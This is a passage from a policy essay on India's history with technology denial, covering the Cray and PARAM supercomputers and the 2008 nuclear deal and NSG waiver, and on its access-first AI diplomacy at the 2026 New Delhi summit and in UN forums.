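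The two governments also disagreed over the model. India asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but Washington offered the single-processor X-MP/14. India settled for the smaller model in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The $20 million sale was the first of such a machine to a developing country. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records that a minister told the upper house of parliament in November that the larger model was "not considered releasable" but that the smaller one used identical processors and met India's needs.

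India got a Cray supercomputer with conditions on who could use it, although in the popular version of the story the United States refused and India built its own. The Cray went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994. Geospatial World describes a US-appointed gatekeeper who watched who came in and what they were processing. India's space agency needed more computing power because its own mainframe took between 8 and 18 hours to process each radar image, but the gatekeeper effectively ruled out using the Cray. In 1992 the Indian press reported that the centre had turned away scientists with urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray's managers cited the report as evidence that the safeguards worked.

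In about 1990, Cray built a second supercomputer for India, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but never delivered it. American agencies argued for two years about how to prevent its use in weapons work, and India withdrew from the deal in December 1992. By the next spring, the technology was eleven years old and nobody else wanted it, so the machine was still in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*).

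### PARAM and the claim of self-reliance

India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 and gave it three years and Rs 375 million (about $12 million). C-DAC's machine, PARAM, linked up to 256 small processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. This approach, called parallel computing, let engineers use ordinary chips instead of the specialised processors in a Cray. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype within about two years and delivered the full machine in August 1991, on time and within budget.

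In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, Patnaik writes that the delays over the weather computer were a major motive for India to build its own supercomputers. He gives equal weight to a belief that India had the talent to do so. The National Aerospace Laboratory had already designed a parallel computer called Flosolver in 1986, according to Frontline's *Towards teraflops*, so some of this work would probably have happened without the Cray dispute, but the dispute brought money and urgency. C-DAC began work after Washington had agreed to sell the first Cray, which suggests that India wanted a computer that no foreign official could supervise.

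In 1993 a PARAM model cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray, and buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. A Cray manager complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies.

Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, but parallel machines often run real programs far below their theoretical peak. According to Patnaik, the first 256-processor PARAM had a peak of 1,000 megaflops (a billion calculations a second) but reached between 100 and 200 in actual use. One Cray X-MP processor had a peak of a little over 200 megaflops, so the first PARAM was roughly comparable to the smaller Cray that Washington had been willing to sell.

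PARAM was also harder to use than the Cray. Engineers tried to move the weather centre's forecasting program from the Cray to PARAM and two other Indian machines. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version and later joined Cray, said that it did not give exact results. C-DAC's director, V.P. Bhatkar, replied that the program was written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had a commercial interest, but India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer, also planned to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs once Washington relaxed its controls.

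Bhatkar objected to the Cray's return. He said Europe used its own supercomputers and the United States had kept out the Japanese, so he saw no reason for India to let the Americans in. Until the American controls eased, they had protected Indian manufacturers as a tariff would.

India never made the processors. Patnaik writes that C-DAC developed everything itself and "only the chips were imported". The first PARAMs used chips designed by Inmos, a British company, but C-DAC soon found them too weak. It switched to Intel chips in 1992, then to Sun's, and to IBM's for the PARAM Padma of 2003. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* reports that C-DAC also designed a communications chip but had it made abroad. A few years later, eight of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were in India, but none was Indian-made, according to CIOL's *The supercomputer commodity*.

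The weather centre went back to Cray in 2018 (Feldman, 2018, *India installs multi petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers*). Its newer computer, installed in 2024, is a Bull machine with American AMD processors (TOP500, *Arunika*). C-DAC has continued to develop other supercomputer parts, including Trinetra, a network that connects the processors in its latest PARAMs (PIB).

Denial thus helped India learn to assemble and program supercomputers, but not to make the processors inside them. The timing also helped, because parallel machines built from ordinary chips were just becoming practical. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study of computer export controls, found that governments could not effectively control some systems. Current controls on AI chips cover processors, the component that India kept importing.

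Rocket engines were harder to replace. Russia cancelled the transfer of cryogenic engine technology to India in 1993 under American pressure, though it still sold India some finished engines. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until 2014.

Gary Milhollin, who ran a non-proliferation research group in Washington and supported the controls, said that India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy of making it hard for the country to buy a Cray. He argued that someone who can make a pistol should not therefore be sold an assault rifle. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cited a US Energy Department study which found that the weapons programmes of India, China and Pakistan could benefit from fast computers. The controls did not prevent India's 1998 tests, but countries had designed nuclear weapons long before supercomputers existed. The policy was inconsistent.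 The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998) reported that in 1996 an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same Bangalore institute that had waited in vain for the second Cray.

### How the nuclear exception came about

By 2005 India was short of uranium, and the United States wanted a closer partnership with India, partly because of China. Their nuclear agreement took more than three years and needed the consent of the US Congress, the IAEA and the NSG.

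The deal began with the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), issued on 18 July. Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and promised to seek changes in American law and international rules so that India could buy nuclear fuel and equipment. Singh promised to separate India's civil and military facilities and put the civil ones under safeguards. He also agreed to continue India's moratorium on testing and match its export controls to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

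In return India would get the same "benefits and advantages" as other leading nuclear countries. But the next day a senior American official, Nicholas Burns, said the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Manmohan Singh told parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme. Rajkumar (2005) called the statement "a sweeping reversal" of American and international policy.

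In March 2006, India set out what it would open to inspectors. Its plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006), would place 14 of the 22 thermal power reactors built or under construction under safeguards by 2014, raising the safeguarded share of thermal capacity from 19 to 65 percent. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards, and two more were Russian reactors whose supply contract required safeguards. India was therefore newly conceding eight reactors while keeping another eight outside safeguards.

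India also excluded its two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It would shut down CIRUS in 2010. A facility could stay off the civil list just because it was part of a larger military complex, and India alone would decide whether future reactors went on the list.

Under the plan, the United States would address the Tarapur problem by helping India build a reserve of fuel to last the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain. In return, India accepted safeguards on its civil facilities "in perpetuity".

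Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006. It let the president waive the full-scope safeguards rule of 1978 for India once several conditions were met, including a credible separation plan, an IAEA agreement and a decision by the NSG. The waiver would end if India tested another device. The act also made it American policy to seek India's help in isolating Iran, though Bush said he would treat such passages as advice.

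The two governments finished their own agreement in July 2007, known as the "123 agreement" after the section of American law that requires one. It repeated the fuel assurances and gave India advance consent to reprocess American fuel in a new plant under safeguards. Either side could end it with a year's notice, after talks that would consider whether a changed security situation had caused the problem. The text did not mention nuclear tests, but the Hyde Act still applied on the American side.

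The IAEA's governing board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India add facilities at its "sole determination". Its preamble notes that India may take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops, but does not define them. India could present the phrase at home as a way out of inspection, while other governments could point to the operative articles, which do not release a reactor from inspection if its fuel runs out.

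The NSG decided by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked an exception. A first meeting in August ended without agreement. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted stricter terms, and the main dispute in September was whether trade should stop automatically after an Indian nuclear test. Pacific Forum (2019) says a statement by Pranab Mukherjee, who was foreign minister again, helped revive the talks on 5 September. Switzerland and New Zealand then accepted a revised text, but Austria and Ireland still objected, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. The group agreed to the exception the next day.

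*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows the group's members to sell India nuclear goods for safeguarded civil facilities despite the full-scope rule. It lists India's commitments as steps taken "voluntarily". The Indian Embassy in Washington published a government statement calling it a "clean waiver".

The 2008 NSG waiver left some limits on nuclear trade with India. It does not mention nuclear tests directly, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports, but it refers members to paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines, which names a nuclear explosion as a reason for urgent consultations. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce weapons material, also remained under separate restrictions. In 2011 the NSG tightened these restrictions so that only NPT members could buy the technology.

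The US House approved the 123 agreement on 27 September 2008 by 298 votes to 117, and the Senate followed on 1 October by 86 to 13. The two governments signed it on 10 October.

| | What India gave | What India kept | What India received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Permanent safeguards on 14 of 22 thermal reactors | Eight thermal reactors and both breeders outside inspection; sole right to classify new ones | Access to foreign reactors and fuel |
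| Weapons material | Closure of CIRUS; support for talks on a production ban | Freedom to continue production | Imported fuel, which eased demand on its own uranium |
| Testing | A repeat of its existing voluntary moratorium | No treaty obligation not to test | NSG trade without an automatic cut-off after a test, though US law has one |
| Exports | Controls that match the NSG and missile lists; no enrichment or reprocessing technology for countries without it | Its own licensing system | Consultation on NSG rule changes, without a vote |
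| Status | No new claim to be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT | Its refusal to join the NPT | An exception to the trade rules |

### The arguments over the deal

Manmohan Singh's government defended the deal as a way to get energy and end three decades of isolation. The energy argument was sound in the short run, since uranium shortages were keeping Indian reactors at roughly half their capacity. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, also argued that importing uranium for civil reactors would let India save its own for weapons.

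The Left parties, whose votes kept the governing coalition in office, saw the deal as part of a wider alignment with Washington. They cited the Hyde Act's passage on Iran, and India had voted against Iran at the IAEA in 2005 and 2006, during the negotiations. But India kept buying Iranian oil for more than a decade after those votes, so the alignment was far from complete. The Left withdrew its support in July 2008, and the government faced a confidence vote on 22 July. Before the vote, opposition members waved bundles of cash in the chamber that they said were bribes. The government won by 275 votes to 256, with help from the regional Samajwadi Party.

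Several retired heads of India's nuclear establishment opposed the deal because they feared India would lose its freedom to test, which was almost the opposite of foreign disarmament groups' objection. India formally kept that freedom, but each imported reactor would give it more to lose by testing, because a test could cut off the fuel. Serving scientists had more success with a narrower demand. Anil Kakodkar, who headed the Department of Atomic Energy, publicly opposed safeguards on the breeder reactors in February 2006, and the plan published the next month exempted those reactors.

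Abroad, the Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, condemned American pressure on the six hesitant governments and said the waiver broke NPT rules.

The NPT's text does not quite support the charge that the waiver violated the treaty. Article III requires safeguards on the material a member sells, and the waiver keeps that requirement. But at a 1995 conference, the NPT's members had agreed that new buyers should first accept full-scope safeguards and make a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India did neither. India itself often cited the broken disarmament promises from the same conference.

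Subrahmanyam's argument about uranium is awkward for supporters of the deal because critics made the same argument. Article I of the NPT forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials answered that a credible separation plan would keep the United States within that rule. Inspectors can check that imported uranium stays in civil reactors, but they can't stop India from making weapons with the domestic uranium it has saved.

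The damage predicted from the deal is harder to find. No country has left the NPT because of it. But soon afterwards China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan without asking the NSG for an exception. Objecting would have been easier if the group had not just made an exception for India.

### Membership, liability and the law of 2025

India got the fuel it wanted, and its reactors ran much better once imported uranium arrived. American companies expected to sell reactors to India but have not built one there under the deal.

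An Indian law passed in 2010, two years after foreign governments had made their concessions, did much to limit the value of the nuclear deal. Most countries make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident and protect the companies that supplied it. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act also let the operator recover money from a supplier whose equipment was defective. This provision was popular in parliament because of memories of Bhopal, where a gas leak from an American-controlled pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Westinghouse and General Electric considered supplier liability an unacceptable risk.

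In December 2025, India replaced its 2010 nuclear liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The new act took effect on 21 December, according to *SHANTI Act*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. It drops the operator's automatic claim over defective equipment, though a contract can still provide for one. It also opens the state-run nuclear business to private companies, but reserves enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production for the government. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, up from about 8.8.

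The practical effect is still small. The government published draft rules for consultation only in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Under the draft, a foreign reactor design must be approved by its home country's regulator and already be operating somewhere (Rai, *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators*). Operators would be liable for accidents regardless of fault. Companies could also build reactors for their own use, including to power data centres (The Tribune, *Draft SHANTI Rules set operator liability, financial safeguards for private nuclear push*).

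The deal also made it possible for India to join groups that Indian officials had long criticised as technology-denial cartels. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement (which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods such as advanced computers) in December 2017, and the Australia Group (which covers chemical and biological materials) in January 2018. Membership gives India a say in the groups' common control lists, but not in the controls that the United States imposes by itself, including its rules on AI chips.

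India applied to the NSG in May 2016 and has not been admitted. China, which belongs to none of the other three groups, has led the opposition. It wants the NSG to agree on general criteria for all countries outside the NPT before admitting any of them, which would also help Pakistan's application. India responds that France belonged to the NSG before it joined the NPT. China's motive is clear, but its demand for one rule for everyone resembles India's earlier demands.

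### Equality or an exception

The joint statement promised India the same benefits as other leading nuclear countries, but India got considerably less. The five recognised powers can withdraw civil facilities from inspection, while India's safeguards are permanent. The five also do not need a waiver to buy nuclear goods, and the NSG's restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing technology do not exclude them. India does have far better terms than Pakistan and Israel, the other nuclear-armed countries that never joined the NPT. It also has one advantage over the treaty's non-nuclear members, since it can import fuel while keeping a weapons programme.

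The waiver was therefore an exception for one country, and India helped to enforce the rule for others by promising not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. That condition divides states by what they possessed at a given time, much as the NPT does, but this time India is on the favoured side. Jaswant Singh had called for either disarmament or an inclusive nuclear order, and in practice the existing order was extended to include India.

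India also accepted rules it had no part in making. It agreed to follow the guidelines of the NSG, whose members need only consult it about changes, and it followed the missile regime's guidelines for about a decade before it could vote on them. This counts against the idea that India will always refuse limits set without it. Indian officials could fairly say that nobody was offering general reform in 2005, and that refusing the exception would not have helped any other country. But the terms suggest that India will accept both unequal treatment and exclusion from rule-making if it keeps the capability it cares about most and gets something valuable in return.

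Few countries could get the same deal. India had a large market, a fairly good record of not passing nuclear technology to others, and a role in American plans to balance China. Pakistan asked Washington for a similar agreement and did not get one, partly because the head of its enrichment programme, A.Q. Khan, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

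## The government's AI position: wider access and voluntary rules

In the nuclear talks of the 1960s, India asked the leading powers to stop building weapons. It has asked the leading AI powers to share their technology, but has not asked them to stop building models. The government calls its position "democratizing AI", meaning affordable access to computing power, data and models for every country. It also prefers international rules to be voluntary. India set out this position most fully at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where it hosted and set the agenda.

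### The case for access first

In the foreword to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), officials call the concentration of AI resources in a few companies and countries a critical challenge for the world. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser made the same complaint in a white paper a month later and proposed treating computing power, datasets and models as shared resources, though mainly within India. Two officials of the IndiaAI Mission, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, applied the argument beyond India, writing that developing countries should go from being "AI takers" to "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*.

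The best version of the argument is that most countries' problem is too little access to useful AI. Hospitals with too few doctors and farmers whose languages chatbots handle badly are already missing out. The catastrophic harms that a limit on frontier models would prevent are in the future, and experts disagree about how likely they are. If governments restrict AI before widening access, people who have had little benefit from it will bear part of the burden. The rules may also favour the leading companies, which can best afford expensive tests and licences.

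Access also affects who can take part in governance. Testing a frontier model takes money, chips and specialists, and few institutions outside the large companies and some state-backed institutes have them. A government without them has to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether a limit is needed. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, made a similar point at the United Nations in July 2026, saying that countries of the Global South (mostly developing countries) could not participate meaningfully in AI governance until the world closed "the glaring capacity gaps" (from Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance at UN Global Dialogue*).

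This is a good argument for paying for access, but a weaker one for putting off restrictions. The hospital and the farmer can mostly use models well below the frontier, so a ceiling on the largest training runs would affect them little at first. It would affect them more over time, because today's frontier model is often the cheap model of two years later. But a cyberattack using a frontier model can reach countries that had no part in building the model, and poor countries may be the least able to recover. Waiting for capacity gaps to close could also delay restrictions by decades, while new frontier models appear every few months.

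An AI agreement could combine wider access with limits, as the NPT does for nuclear technology, by offering chips and training to countries that accept the limits.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

India did not always put access ahead of safety in its diplomacy. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, India joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to AI safety in the main text of each summit.

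| Summit | Endorsers | References to safety | India's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Did not endorse the leaders' text; joined the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Co-chaired and endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | Hosted and endorsed |

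A month after Bletchley, India chaired the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU, and hosted its annual summit. In their declaration, members expressed concern about AI's risks and called for fair access to computing power and datasets. At India's urging, they also added farming to the group's priorities.

India's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration was probably less significant than it looks, because the leaders' session included only the G7 and a few guests. The declaration's endorsers said they would create or expand AI safety institutes and protect democratic values, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*. The day after the leaders' session, India joined more than two dozen governments in a ministers' statement, which recognised that frontier models might help someone make chemical or biological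 weapons.

India co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025. In a statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the endorsers praised the earlier safety summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that governance must ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, according to NDTV's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence*. India was thus asking for wider access in a forum that still explicitly discussed safety. The United States and Britain refused to endorse the statement. Britain thought it was too weak on national security and unclear on global governance, while US Vice President J.D. Vance wanted less talk of safety and warned against heavy regulation.

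### The wording of the Declaration

India called its own summit an "impact" summit, and the main result was the New Delhi Declaration. More than 100 countries took part in seven working groups, or "Chakras", according to PIB. Their subjects became the Declaration's seven pillars, in this order:

1. democratizing AI resources
2. economic growth and social good
3. secure and trusted AI
4. science
5. access for social empowerment
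6. human capital
7. resilience, innovation and efficiency

The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is under a thousand words long. It contains "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, but not "safety" or "risk".

The text uses cautious verbs as well as cautious adjectives. Under the first pillar, the endorsers "take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. In UN practice, this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. They also take note of a collection of successful AI projects and a network of scientific institutions. The firmest language is on energy, where they recognise that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems.

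The pillar on security has only two paragraphs. Its main sentence recognises the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". This puts companies ahead of governments but doesn't rule out legislation. A law can be an appropriate policy framework, so the European Union could sign without giving up its AI Act.

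In the preamble, the endorsers promise to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and the description of the Charter adds respect for national laws. For India, these phrases recall its long objection to outside rules and inspectors. They were also useful to China, which controls what its models may output, and to the United States, which did not want an international regulator. Governments with very different policies could sign because none had to change those policies.

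Reports of how many signed the declaration varied for several weeks. On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) listed 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) combined countries and organisations into a total of 88, while The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, counted only the countries.

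Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) gives an intermediate list that includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The foreign ministry's list also includes Colombia, which brings the total to 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. Some later accounts, including the Carnegie India essays, count the two organisations twice by giving 92 countries plus the organisations.

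The United States, China, Russia and all 27 members of the European Union endorsed the summit's main text, but only 12 African countries did. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan did not. About 118 countries took part in the summit, so more than two dozen of them did not endorse the text. India got more governments to agree than any previous host, but it did less well among the developing countries it says it speaks for.

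### What the Charter and the Commitments require

A working group of over 30 countries, led by the senior Indian civil servant Saurabh Garg, produced the Charter. In the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), the organisers say they started with the concerns of countries with little AI instead of the positions of the leading AI countries. The countries they consulted worried about the concentration of computing power, poor access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms. The group also proposed MAITRI, a platform to connect governments and researchers with shared AI resources.

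The Charter does not oblige anyone to supply those resources. No country has to contribute chips, pay for them or lift export controls, and the Declaration specifies no funding or deadline. The Declaration summarises the Charter's aims as promoting access, supporting locally relevant innovation and strengthening "resilient AI ecosystems". Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter itself, so The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* is misleading when it says that the Declaration's signatories agreed to it. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further and told reporters that "all" had accepted the democratization of AI resources.

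The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are for companies. Thirteen developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI. They made two promises:

- To publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems before the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. Governments could use the figures to study effects on jobs, skills and productivity, the IT ministry explained in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.
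- To improve how they test models in different languages and cultures, above all those that current tests neglect.

The Commitments are more concrete than the Charter, since anyone will be able to check in 2027 whether a company has published its figures. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the signatories will probably report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a disclosure scheme that the G7 set up. A company that publishes nothing faces no penalty. Unlike the companies' promises at Seoul, the Commitments do not cover dangerous capabilities.

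The promise on languages still has some value. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind and credit years of work by researchers and advocates. This promise is also somewhat relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in a language its developer hardly tested. The promise on usage data could burden small companies most. Abhivardhan, who heads an Indian industry forum on AI and law, told Mint (*India pitches inclusive AI roadmap to the world*) that startups already spend Rs 2 lakh to 10 lakh (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare even small datasets.

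### How much of this was American

On 20 February, before the Declaration came out, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wanted each country to govern AI for itself (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that a new UN forum on AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also warned against treating AI as the world had treated nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that governments had abandoned.

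Kratsios's speech itself did not soften the Declaration. Ten days earlier, on 10 February, the Council of the European Union circulated a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which already had every "voluntary" and "non-binding" of the final version and the same paragraph on security. The drafters then corrected some spelling and grammar and added the endorsers' names. But the cover note calls the draft "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, and American negotiators could have asked for changes to it. They may not have needed to, since everyone knew that the United States had refused to sign in Paris.

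The words missing from the Declaration are better evidence. India's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading in the Declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The group's proposed AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing models, became the Trusted AI Commons. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The Declaration also does not mention human rights or the United Nations.

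India itself had no objection to language on safety and human rights. It had co-chaired a Paris statement that included both. In Geneva five months after the summit, when India did not need an American signature, its minister spoke of a "safe" AI future, named human rights as a founding principle and called the UN the right place to reach agreement. The simplest explanation is that India gave up this language to get the United States to sign. Other endorsers, such as Russia and Iran, may also have welcomed the omission of human rights.

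American pressure explains the lack of obligations less well. No previous summit had produced binding rules, and there is no public record of India proposing any for this one. India designed the Commitments for companies and made them voluntary. It also favours light regulation at home. Without the United States there, the Declaration would probably have included more on safety and rights, but no more obligations.

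India also had its own reasons to want the American signature. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing critical minerals and AI infrastructure. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described this as a sign of warmer relations after a quarrel over Russian oil. Kratsios also agreed with part of India's case, saying that developing countries were falling behind and that a focus on speculative risks kept them out of the AI economy. He proposed that they buy American technology, with help from American development finance and volunteers. He also promised "strategic autonomy", a phrase that Indian officials have long used.

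### The criticism and the replies

Critics in India thought the government had conceded too much to reach agreement. An article in Deccan Herald's *AI summit* argued that the search for consensus had produced a weak document that did little for vulnerable people in the Global South. It pointed out that the earlier summits had all used the language of fundamental rights, and that civil society had little part in the drafting. The Declaration doesn't mention linguistic diversity either, although India has campaigned for it and put it into the companies' Commitments.

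The government replied that earlier summits, including Paris, had failed to reach consensus, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. This reply has some merit, because the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, and any future limit on frontier AI would need both countries. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes international regulators. But the American signature shows only that the United States will sign a text that requires nothing of it, and it is still unknown whether it would accept a slightly stronger one.

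The lack of obligations hurts India's own cause most. Officials told the Indian Express that the Declaration would counter the concentration of AI in a few Western companies, but a country that wants more computing power cannot use the Declaration to get any. The Charter is vaguer than the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology. India could, for instance, have asked the richest endorsers to provide a stated amount of computing time to poorer countries. Their answers would have shown which of them supported access in practice rather than only in principle.

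Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, also object to dependence on large American firms. They contrast the Declaration's non-binding support for open technology with recent trade agreements, in which India and other countries accept real obligations on data flows and intellectual property. They add that India's latest budget gave tax breaks to foreign cloud companies that build data centres there. They think the summit could encourage poor countries to supply free data and testing to companies that keep the profits.

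Defenders of India's approach answer that no country can build everything itself. Brookings and a European think tank recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others, diversifies its suppliers and builds what it reasonably can, and they cite India as a good example. Indian groups also pledged the largest investments around the summit, with $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani. That weakens the charge that India handed its AI industry to foreigners, although even Indian-owned data centers will still use mostly American chips.

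Singh and colleagues defend India's decision to make development a main subject of AI diplomacy instead of something to discuss after safety. Carnegie India helped one of the summit's working groups, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the essays fairly report that India did not press for the word "safety" in the Declaration, though the Safe and Trusted AI group kept working on shared tests. At the wider event, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, presented an international report on the risks of advanced AI.

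That answers the charge that India ignored safety, but not the narrower criticism that it drew governments' attention away from frontier models at a bad time. Those models were quickly becoming more capable, and the summits were the main place where heads of government discussed them. One proposal in the Carnegie India collection is for Switzerland to use the 2027 summit to discuss an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that would audit models for countries that cannot afford to do so themselves. This would serve both safety and wider access by giving more countries the means to check frontier AI. India's argument about capacity is strongest on this point.

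### India at the United Nations and in BRICS

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that Kratsios had criticised, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Prokerala's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that India had supported the process and that the organisers had held one of their consultations alongside the New Delhi summit. Kirti Vardhan Singh told the Geneva meeting that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He said the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles, though none of them is in the Declaration.

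He also called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", which it is not. NDTV's *India's Opening*, an opinion article sympathetic to India, explains that the Dialogue's designers modelled it on the Internet Governance Forum, where everyone may speak and nobody can impose a decision. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). By backing the UN, India openly disagreed with Washington about where countries should discuss AI, but it gave up little by doing so because the Dialogue cannot limit anyone.

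The same article has some of the best evidence that other states share India's view. The organisers received over 1,500 submissions before the session, and governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building above safety. This supports the claim that access is the first concern of many states. It is less clear that their people agree, because the other groups ranked safety higher.

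India's conduct in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia but not the United States, helps distinguish its preferences from American ones. In July 2025, Modi and the other BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro. It called for global governance centred on the UN, respect for national sovereignty and wider access for developing countries, but set no limit on what anyone could build. India took over the chair from Brazil in January 2026, so it inherited this statement a few weeks before its own AI summit. The Rio statement is more supportive of the UN than the New Delhi Declaration, as one would expect from a group without the United States, but it demands no more of the countries that signed it.

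By September 2026, world leaders were calling for stronger oversight of frontier AI, while India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called for greater inclusion of the Global South and for human-centric governance, according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026). Inclusion would give India a say in how such oversight worked, but India could still refuse to let anyone oversee its own models.

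## Does the nuclear comparison fit AI? Indian arguments for defiance and for early engagement

Indian officials ask for a share of AI, but they do not appear to have called the emerging AI order a new "nuclear apartheid". Commentators outside the government compare the AI and nuclear orders, but disagree about the lesson for India. Some think India should build its own frontier models first, because powerful countries accommodate only those that already have the technology. Others think India lost decades of access to technology through its dispute over nuclear rules, and should now work with the United States and help write the rules for AI early.

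### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

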